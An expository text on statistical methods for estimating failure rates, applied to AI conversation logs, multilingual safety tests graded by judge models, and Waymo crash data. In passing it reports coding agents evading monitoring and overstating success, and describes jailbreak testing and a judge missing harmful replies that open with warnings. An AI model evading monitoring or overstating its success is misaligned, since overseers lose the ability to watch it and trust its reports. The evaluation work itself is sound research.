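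WildChat may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misbehaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary failures, such as making things up, in which case the agreement between the rankings is weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

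### Weighting the conversations

A researcher who knows how today's use differs from the sample can correct for it. *Importance weighting* gives each sampled conversation the weight

w = q / p,

where p is the share of its kind of use in the sample and q is the share in the target population. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed conversations divided by the sum of all the weights. With strata, this is the reweighting described in the first section. The general version also works when every conversation has its own probability of being in the sample.

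Suppose a company has sampled 100,000 conversations, of which 1% are agentic and the rest are ordinary chats, but 30% of use among next year's customers will be agentic. To match next year's mix, each agentic conversation gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each chat a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. If agentic conversations fail 0.2% of the time and chats 0.02%, the failure rate is about 22 per 100,000 in the raw sample but 74 per 100,000 for next year's customers.

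The weighted estimate is right on average, but much less precise than 100,000 conversations would suggest. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size here is 100,000² / (1,000 × 30² + 99,000 × 0.71²), or about 10,500. That is about a tenth of the actual sample, because 1,000 conversations receive 30% of the total weight.

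Even 10,500 is too high here, because the formula assumes that failures are equally common in both kinds of use. With the failure rates above, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 4,100 conversations drawn directly from the target population. The estimate depends mainly on agentic failures, and the company should expect to see only two. There is a 14% chance that it sees none, in which case its estimate would be about 14 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the true rate.

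Another 9,000 ordinary chats would raise the effective sample size by less than 50, and it would never exceed about 11,100 however many were added. Another 9,000 agentic conversations would instead raise it to about 71,700.

If the sample contains no agentic conversations, p is zero and the weight 0.30/0 is undefined. This is a failure of overlap, so the company can only calculate a range, as with the deployments that supplied no data. Even if it knows the exact rate for chats, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.014% and 30.014%. The ChatGPT study has the same limitation for API and Codex users because its main sample includes none of them.

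Overlap can also fail unnoticed if the categories are too broad. WildChat contains plenty of programming questions, and so does Codex traffic. An analyst who put both under "coding" could calculate reasonable weights, but giving more weight to 2023 questions about single functions wouldn't show how often a model fails in sessions with hundreds of tool calls. Some data on coding agent sessions do exist. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, some of them from the public dataset SWE-chat. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. Several thousand sessions are enough to measure failures that common, although the users in such a dataset may again differ from a particular company's customers.

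Test sets of difficult prompts also have an overlap problem. They include only messages on which earlier models failed, so they can't detect a new model's failures on messages that those models handled well, however the analyst weights the results.

Weights can also help researchers study rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then using weights to correct for the oversampling.

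For example, suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, and only in a risky kind of conversation that makes up 0.1% of traffic. An ordinary sample of a million conversations would probably miss it. A million conversations of the risky kind would contain about 100 cases, or one in 10,000. Multiplying that rate by 0.1% gives the correct overall rate. But the developer has to know in advance which conversations are risky, because any failures elsewhere would go uncounted.

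### Pooling different kinds of product change

Companies use tests not just to predict a model's failure rate but also to decide whether to release a change without the usual A/B test, which randomly gives some real users the old version and others the new one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues that a company can skip the A/B test only if improvements in its own test predicted improvements in A/B tests for earlier changes of the same kind.

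R² measures the strength of this relationship. It is the share of the variation in real effects that a straight-line prediction from the test results explains, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. Schultzberg simulated two classes of change, meant to resemble small edits to a model's instructions and replacements of the whole model. R² was 0.72 for the first class and 0.02 for the second. When he pooled them, it was 0.27, which is too low for the first class and too high for the second.

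The pooled figure leads to bad decisions. Schultzberg used the pooled data to set a rule for releasing changes without an A/B test, meant to ensure that at most 5% of those changes would fail to help users. In the class with an R² of 0.02, the rule let 9.8% of changes skip the test, and 10.6% of those did not help. A rule based on that class alone would have required an A/B test for every change.

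Pooling can even create a relationship that exists in neither class. Suppose the average effect of a change, both in the test and in real use, is −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Within each class, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Pooling adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. The test results are useful for distinguishing the two classes, but not for distinguishing good changes from bad ones within either class. The pooled AUROC in the hospital study had a similar problem, because most of its comparisons were between patients at different hospitals.

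The same effect may make deployment simulation look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reproduce that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation across the 20 categories is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous release's rates, which contain no information about the new model.

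Forecasting how much each rate will change is a better test. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the forecast and actual changes is only 0.39. It rises to 0.73 when calculator hacking is excluded, so the simulation seems to contain information about the new model, but one very inaccurate forecast can hide much of it. The forecast and actual changes are both measured from the same earlier rate, and random error in that rate would make both correlations somewhat too high.

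Schultzberg adds that a company that releases changes on test results alone, and runs A/B tests only on the doubtful ones, stops learning whether those results still predict anything. He recommends also running A/B tests on a random selection of the changes it would otherwise release without them. Deployment simulation already includes a similar check, since its last step measures the real rates after release. If the developer decides not to release a model, there are no real rates to measure, so nobody finds out whether an alarming forecast was right.

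## Ten languages and vulnerable users: when the measurement itself differs

OpenAI graded its simulated and real ChatGPT conversations with the same instructions, so a failure meant much the same thing in both. A developer that compares languages or groups of users can't assume this. If annotators are stricter in French than in English, or an automatic judge misses half the failures in Japanese, the recorded rates will differ even if the model behaves identically. Reweighting can't correct the rates because it only changes how much each one counts.

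### Two models in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They ran it in the months up to February 2025 on two models with freely downloadable parameters, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The paper labels the models A and B in its results without revealing which is which.

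The English test had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of these prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results.

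Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and wrote a guide for annotators. A third model judged each reply acceptable or unacceptable. Annotators at the institutes then labelled the replies themselves, and their labels took precedence over the judge model's.

On average, 85.1% of model A's replies and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Scores in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10–15% of it. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking and, in most languages, strongest on intellectual property. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, scores were lower in English than in other languages, about 8% below the best language for model A and 14% below it for model B.

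Overall results in French and English differed by only about one percentage point. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking.

The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement | A problem that annotators reported |
|---|---|---|
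| Japanese | 18.9% | Many replies were in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its replies in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | The judge accepted replies that leaked part of a user's name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge overlooked refusals unless they came first |
| French | 8.3% | The judge sometimes treated a warning as enough |
| Korean | 6.7% | Four human reviewers often disagreed with one another |

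Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automatic judging in a later joint test of AI agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They point out that no Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages.

### Model, translation or grading

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the joint test as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English. That is plausible, but a gap between two languages in this test could also come from differences in the prompts or the graders.

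Not every language had the same prompts. The Cantonese and Farsi tests had no jailbreaking prompts, which made up 36% of the English test. If a model in every language handled 50% of jailbreaking prompts and 90% of all others acceptably, it would score about 76% on the full test and 90% in Cantonese. This gap is a mix shift, which an analyst can remove by comparing only the kinds of harm that both tests include. Vij and colleagues note that their headline figures may leave out languages with partial translations.

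Translation causes a problem that is harder to fix. One English prompt used the word "forge" in a request about handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent. If the model refuses in English and helps in Malay, its safeguards may still be equally good in both languages, because the two requests were different.

Annotators also applied the shared guide differently. In one case, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Local law matters too. The Canadian annotator of the Cantonese replies pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so asking for its text there isn't an attempt to break the law. Because the institutes interpreted the guide locally, averaging their results also averages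 their standards.

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the content of the replies, so annotators' strictness is unlikely to explain most of them. But a bad translation also changes the content of a reply, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the difference comes from the models' safeguards.

### What the judge missed in Japanese

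The Japanese institute published enough detail to measure the judge's errors on 400 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime. It called the two models 1 and 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that annotators found unacceptable | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Replies that the judge found unacceptable | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable replies that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
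| Acceptable replies that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed about half of model 1's unacceptable replies and nearly two thirds of model 2's. Yet it agreed with the annotators on whether model 2's replies were acceptable 95% of the time. Most of those replies were acceptable, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the annotators 92.5% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge measures failures well. The judge's actual error rates may be higher, because the annotators could see its verdict before giving their own.

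If the judge flags a share *a* of unacceptable replies and wrongly flags a share *b* of acceptable ones, and the true failure rate is *t*, then

flagged rate = a·t + b·(1 − t), so t = (flagged rate − b) / (a − b).

An analyst who knows *a* and *b* can use this to correct the judge's rate, but those values have to come from the right data. For model 1, *a* is 41/81, or 0.51, and *b* is zero. Using these values to correct model 2's flagged rate of 2.8% gives 5.4%, but the annotators found 7.5%.

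The judge's errors probably depend on how each model tends to reply. In the joint test, the judge erred most often when a reply began with a warning but then gave harmful help. A model that often replies this way will look safer than it is, and models may do so more in some languages than in others.

### No failures in 75 English prompts

Even with a perfect judge, the overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. A judge model flagged none of the English replies as unsafe, but 35 of the 375 in other languages (9.3%). It flagged 8 replies each in Swahili and Bengali, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 5 in Tagalog.

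If every prompt has equal weight, the failure rate is 35/450, or 7.8%. This is the rate for a population that uses all six languages equally. If 90% of the target population's use is in English and the rest is split evenly among the other five languages, the rate is 0.1 × 9.3%, or about 0.9%.

The 0.9% figure is imprecise because 90% of its weight comes from only 75 English prompts. If the true English rate were 4%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 75 attempts, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 9.3%, or about 4.5%. It would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure to show with similar confidence that the English rate is below 0.1%.

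Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large between English and the other languages would have a probability of 0.0013 if their true rates were equal. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 requests, each in five translations.

The judge adds more uncertainty because it was a model with only a billion parameters and no native speakers checked its labels. If it missed half of the unsafe replies, as the judge in the joint test did for model 1 in Japanese, the true rate in the five other languages would be about 19%, and the English rate could be as high as 8%. If it caught every unsafe reply but wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones in those five languages, their true rate would be only 4.6%.

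To check the translations, Gaikwad kept only the prompts on which two translators roughly agreed, and each language's rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad regards the measured rates as a lower bound, since requests adapted to local culture might get past the safeguards more often. That is reasonable only if the judge raised few false alarms.

### Harmless because they failed

Gaikwad's original sample also included 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so it would have appeared to respect copyright better in Yoruba. Gaikwad left these requests out of the results.

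Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found the same problem with other kinds of harm. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page that would help with the task. For four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they looked at the answers given after the model opened the page. On average, 64.3% of these answers were harmful when the request was in English, compared with 52.7% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

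Nawal and colleagues estimate that refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while answers that failed to do the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, the models could explain the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. Better training in Igbo could therefore raise the rate of harmful answers without making a model refuse less often.

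A useless answer does no harm, so a developer measuring how much harm the current model does can count it as a success. But that count is misleading if the developer wants to know whether the safeguards will hold in the next, more capable model. Labeling refusals separately from failed attempts to answer would serve both purposes.

That label also needs checking, because Nawal and colleagues used a model to sort the answers and had no human labels to compare it with. Native speakers gave the same harm rating as the judge for 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese and 78% of Hindi. No native speakers checked the ratings in the other four languages.

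### The same advice for different users

Graders can also misjudge a reply because they don't know who received it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to develop 48 general questions on eight topics, such as dieting and debt, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

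People with experience in health care or financial advice wrote descriptions of imaginary clients. Kempermann and colleagues selected 72 of these, nine for each topic, with equal numbers of clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, ill and isolated at once. OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without any information about the user and then with a client's description. The model that wrote the answer never saw the description, so the answers were identical. These are the average scores over the three models:

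| What the grader knew | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| User of low vulnerability | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| User of medium vulnerability | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| User of high vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from about 5, which the scale calls "safe", to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". In one case, a 17-year-old girl recovering from anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less and weighing herself regularly, and mentioned eating disorders only at the end. That may be decent advice for many adults, but it could cause this girl to relapse.

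The grader's first score could still be right on average. If 90% of users had low vulnerability and 5% were in each of the other groups, the average health score would be 5.1, almost the same as the score without any information. But the people most at risk would get advice rated two points lower.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare o3's scores with those of human experts. They also told o3 it could take off one point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users of low vulnerability, so part of the gap may come from that instruction.

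Real users often mention their circumstances, which might lead to better answers. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts either by asking professionals which were most relevant or by asking regular users of language models which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, and which one they used made no significant difference.

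With five relevant facts, the gap between the grader's two scores for highly vulnerable users shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from about 2.2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. These gaps seem to be averages that ignore which score was higher. Users of low vulnerability had a gap of 0.7–0.8 points in both subjects, so most of the extra gap for highly vulnerable users disappeared in finance, but much of it remained in health.

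### Why new weights don't help

Suppose a model fails 4% of the time in both English and Telugu, but the judge catches 90% of the English failures and 45% of the Telugu ones, with no false alarms. The measured failure rates are then 3.6% in English and 1.8% in Telugu. Every weighted average of these rates lies between them, so no choice of weights can give the true rate of 4%.

Weights also can't adjust for something the logs leave out, as with the email agents whose instructions were sometimes vague. In another invented example, a model's dieting advice is unsafe for 20% of vulnerable users and 1% of other users. Vulnerable people make up 5% of a general chatbot's users and half of the users of a clinic's app, so the true failure rates are 1.95% and 10.5%. If the logs record only the topic, using importance weighting to predict the clinic's rate from the chatbot's data still gives 1.95%.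 If the graders don't know who the users are either, they may miss most of the extra failures and report about 1% for both products.

An analyst could partly solve this with Kempermann and colleagues' method, which scores each answer separately for each type of user. The analyst can then weight the scores by how common those types are in the target population, without knowing who sent which message. The weighting assumes that vulnerable people ask the same questions as everyone else and get the same answers. Both assumptions are doubtful, since someone with an eating disorder may ask about dieting more often, and mentioning the disorder may change the answer.

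### Checking the graders

One way to compare graders is to have them all label a common set of replies, called *anchor items*. Bilingual annotators in Paris and Nairobi could both label 200 English replies from the joint test. If Paris rejected 20% of them and Nairobi 12%, the two groups would be applying different standards, and that difference could explain part of any gap between the French and Kiswahili results. The method works only if annotators are as strict in their own language as they are in English. Questions that depend on local law are better left out of the anchor set, because annotators in different countries should sometimes answer them differently.

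Anchor items don't reveal translation errors. To find those, testers could use a second, independent translation or have native speakers write new prompts with the same purpose.

Double annotation, in which two people label the same reply without seeing each other's answer, shows how much the labels depend on the individual. The Farsi and Telugu results each relied on one annotator. In Korean, one reviewer sometimes changed a label on a second reading, so labels might vary somewhat even with perfectly consistent instructions. Double annotation within one office also would not reveal a misreading of the guide that both colleagues share, though anchor items might.

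The most useful check on an automatic judge is to have people review all the replies it flags and a random sample of those it accepts, separately for each stratum. In the Japanese test, the judge accepted 389 of model 2's replies, about 5% of which were unacceptable. Annotators who checked only 100 of the 389 would have found about five unacceptable replies, and could have put the true failure rate between 5% and 14%, compared with the judge's 2.8%.

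Checking 100 replies for each combination of two models, ten languages and five kinds of harm would require 10,000 human labels. A developer with a smaller budget could check more replies in languages that a large share of the target population speaks, or where the first few checks show that the judge misses a lot.

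## Driverless cars in several cities: crash rates and reweighting by exposure

A crash is easier to recognise than an unsafe answer in Telugu, and a driverless car records how far it has driven and on which streets. Under its Standing General Order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies that run such cars in the United States to report crashes but not mileage. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, states that only Waymo has published both its crashes and its miles by small map area. Outsiders can therefore reweight Waymo's data by exposure themselves.

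### Four cities and one rate

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. For exposure, it estimates from Waymo's published totals that the cars drove 116 million miles in that period, and divides these miles among the cities in proportion to the total miles Waymo had driven in each up to December 2025. The last two columns of the table divide the same 116 million miles differently, as explained below.

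| City | Crashes | Miles, Jang's estimate (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Miles, recent shares (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.9 | 31.8 | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.2 | 35.2 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | 116.0 | 5.6 |

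By Jang's estimates, the pooled rate is 5.6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo drove equally far in each city and every city's rate stayed the same, the pooled rate would be 6.8, or 22% higher. Phoenix's weight would fall from 40% to 25%, and Austin's would rise from 6% to 25%. The increase would come entirely from the change in weights, as in Simpson's paradox.

However, the 22% depends on how Jang allocated the miles. Cumulative shares reflect years of driving, so they probably give too few recent miles to a newer city such as Austin. Austin's total was 3.22 million miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 21.06 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety website. The cars drove almost 18 million miles there in that year, but Jang assigned Austin only 7.29 million for a slightly shorter period.

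The last two columns split the 116 million miles among the cities according to each city's share of the growth over that year. Austin's rate drops to 6.0 and Phoenix's rises to 4.2. With equal miles in every city, the overall rate would be 5.6, the same as the pooled rate. The whole 22% could therefore come from the mileage estimates.

The total of 116 million is probably also too low. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles, including Atlanta, by the end of March 2026, up about 124 million from June 2025. A higher total would lower every city's rate by the same proportion, so it would not affect the comparison between cities.

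The counts also include minor crashes, regardless of fault. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Jang notes that the rate of reported crashes is roughly ten times the rate of liability claims in an earlier insurance study. If we count only crashes with a reported injury, Austin has the lowest rate of any Waymo city, at 0.52 per million miles. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving in Austin, though most of that driving took place in the past year. Austin can therefore rank as the worst or best city, depending on the mileage estimate and the definition of a crash.

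### Direct standardisation

An analyst can reweight two populations to the same mix of strata (the standard mix), a method epidemiologists call *direct standardisation*. A difference between the two reweighted results then can't come from a difference in their mixes.

Data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, provide an example. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept the crashes that clearly or possibly met this standard, which left 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

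| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.20 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.03 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.17 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 49.96 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's pooled crash rate is 68% below the human one, but Waymo drove 32% of its miles in San Francisco, compared with 12% for human drivers. Whether we standardise to Waymo's mix of cities or the human mix makes little difference to this comparison. Standardising the human rates to Waymo's mix gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower. Standardising Waymo's rates to the human mix gives 1.29, which is 68% below the human rate.

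If all four cities are given equal weight, Waymo's rate becomes 1.86 and the human rate 3.63, so the reduction shrinks to 49%. Two crashes in Austin account for almost half of Waymo's standardised rate under this weighting. With so few crashes, a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true rate in Austin runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

### Matching human drivers to the same streets

Cities are rather large strata. A taxi service drives mostly where people want taxis, which may be the busiest and most dangerous part of town. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they calculated the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo drove there:

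adjusted benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles.

This is direct standardisation with Waymo's driving as the standard mix. It estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo. Overlap was almost complete, because only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells without human traffic data.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, using only five strata. In the table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the human average for the whole day.

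| Time | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 to 6:00 am | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 |
| 6:00 to 9:00 am | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 |
| 9:00 am to 3:30 pm | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 to 6:30 pm | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3:00 am | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 |

Multiplying Waymo's share by the relative rate in each row and adding the results gives 1.08, or 1.07 with unrounded figures. If people drove at the same hours as Waymo, they would crash about 7% more often than they do now.

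Location made a bigger difference. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. The increase was 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. For serious injuries, the rate rose by 47% in San Francisco but showed no clear change in Los Angeles.

The area used for the comparison can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for San Francisco was only 2.40, largely because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% below that benchmark, 73% below the county rate of 5.86 and 81% below the adjusted rate of 8.08. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different years and vehicle types, but they suggest that the 35% reduction in the IIHS study understates the difference on the streets where Waymo drove.

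The adjustment also has to change as the service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, where human drivers crash less than in the rest of the city, so the adjusted benchmark was below the county average. It rose well above the average after Waymo expanded into the busy north-east. A rise in Waymo's own crash rate over that period could have come from riskier streets, even if the cars drove just as well.

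More recently, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for place, hour and day together, using 127 million miles driven up to September 2025. The adjusted human benchmark was 1.41 to 1.71 times the unadjusted one, depending on the type of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the rate would still have been about 69% to 75% lower than the benchmark.

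### The latest results

Waymo's website now has crash data for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its benchmarks adjust for place but not for time of day. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
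| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human benchmark crash rates vary much more between cities than Waymo's do. Waymo's crash rate is higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but its reduction relative to human drivers is also larger in Atlanta, because human drivers there crash so often. Passengers can judge the risk of a ride from Waymo's rate, but a city deciding whether to welcome the cars may care more about the reduction.

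Like the rate, the pooled reduction depends on the mix of cities. If each city's results stayed the same but Waymo drove only in Phoenix and Los Angeles, with equal miles in each, its pooled reduction would be 68%. With equal miles in San Francisco and Atlanta instead, it would be 89%.

For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the website reports a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction in Atlanta is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence about safety in Atlanta.

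The website also sorts crashes into types, a method described by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. These are the largest groups of crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
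| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Another driver probably hit the Waymo car in most of them. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind in 13, and Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead in 2. The overall reduction of 82% therefore combines the near-elimination of some kinds of crash with a much smaller reduction in rear-end crashes, which Waymo can only partly control.

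### Partial pooling

In a city with few miles, the local crash rate is unreliable, but the pooled rate ignores local conditions. *Partial pooling* combines the two. Insurers call it credibility weighting and often use this formula:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate, where Z = w / (w + K).

Here w is the city's exposure in millions of miles, and K is the exposure at which the local and pooled rates count equally. K equals the variance of results within a city, scaled to a million miles, divided by the variance of the true rates between cities. It is large when results fluctuate a lot within each city, which keeps the estimate close to the pooled rate, and small when the true rates differ a lot between cities, which gives local data more weight.

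Jang's figures imply a K of about 56 million miles. For Austin, Z is 7.29/(7.29 + 56), or 0.115, and the estimate is

0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles.

Phoenix, with the most miles, has a Z of 0.455, so even there more than half of the estimate comes from the pooled rate.

The result depends heavily on K. If results within a city varied only by chance, K would be about 0.7 million miles and the estimate for Austin would be 9.7. Jang calculated the variation from separate results for each quarter and software version, which differed far more than chance would explain. Part of this variation may be an artefact, because the public data don't include each version's mileage. The estimate of 6.1 is close to the local rate of 6.0 that we get from recent mileage shares, but this is partly luck, because partial pooling corrects for noise in the local rate, not for a wrong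 number of miles.

Jang also tested how well data from three cities predict crashes in the fourth. A model with one crash rate for all cities did much worse than models that let the rate differ by city. A model that based each city's estimate more on data from cities with similar streets did no better than one that gave all the other cities equal weight. Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve cities would be needed to reliably detect an advantage from accounting for street similarity.

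An AI developer could use the same formula for a new customer with only a few hundred conversations. The formula would work well if the customer resembled the others, but it could hide a real local problem. Suppose Waymo enters a city where its cars handle a common type of junction badly, and they have 40 crashes in the first 2 million miles, or 20 per million. With K at 56, Z is only 0.034, and the estimate is 6.1, barely above the pooled rate of 5.6. If the local rate stayed at 20, the estimate would not reach 10 until the cars had driven about 25 million miles and had almost 500 crashes.

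Yet the problem is obvious from the first 40 crashes. At the pooled rate, we would expect about 11, and the probability of 40 or more would be less than one in a billion. The developer should therefore calculate a partially pooled estimate, which is useful for setting an insurance premium, and also compare each new site's count with the expected number to alert the safety team when a site has far too many crashes.

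Partially pooled rates are also fitted quantities, so averaging them may not give back the pooled rate. The average of Jang's four estimates, weighted by miles, is 5.4 instead of 5.6, because partial pooling raises Phoenix's low rate by a smaller fraction of its distance from the pooled rate than it lowers Austin's high one. Insurers can avoid this by replacing the pooled rate in the formula with an average of the city rates weighted by Z, which is about 5.9 here. The average of the estimates weighted by miles is then exactly 5.6.

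### Differences that the strata miss

Adjusting for place and time can leave other differences between human drivers and Waymo cars. Chen and colleagues had no human mileage by type of weather, and their adjustment for place left out some local roads. Within a map cell, people and Waymo cars may still use different streets. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so reweighting data from those cities cannot predict crash rates in a Minneapolis winter.

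Crash reporting differs too. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark on its website to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction uses a national average, but the true rate may vary between cities. The minimum damage that requires a police report also varied by state in the IIHS study, from $300 in Arizona to $1,000 in California and Texas.

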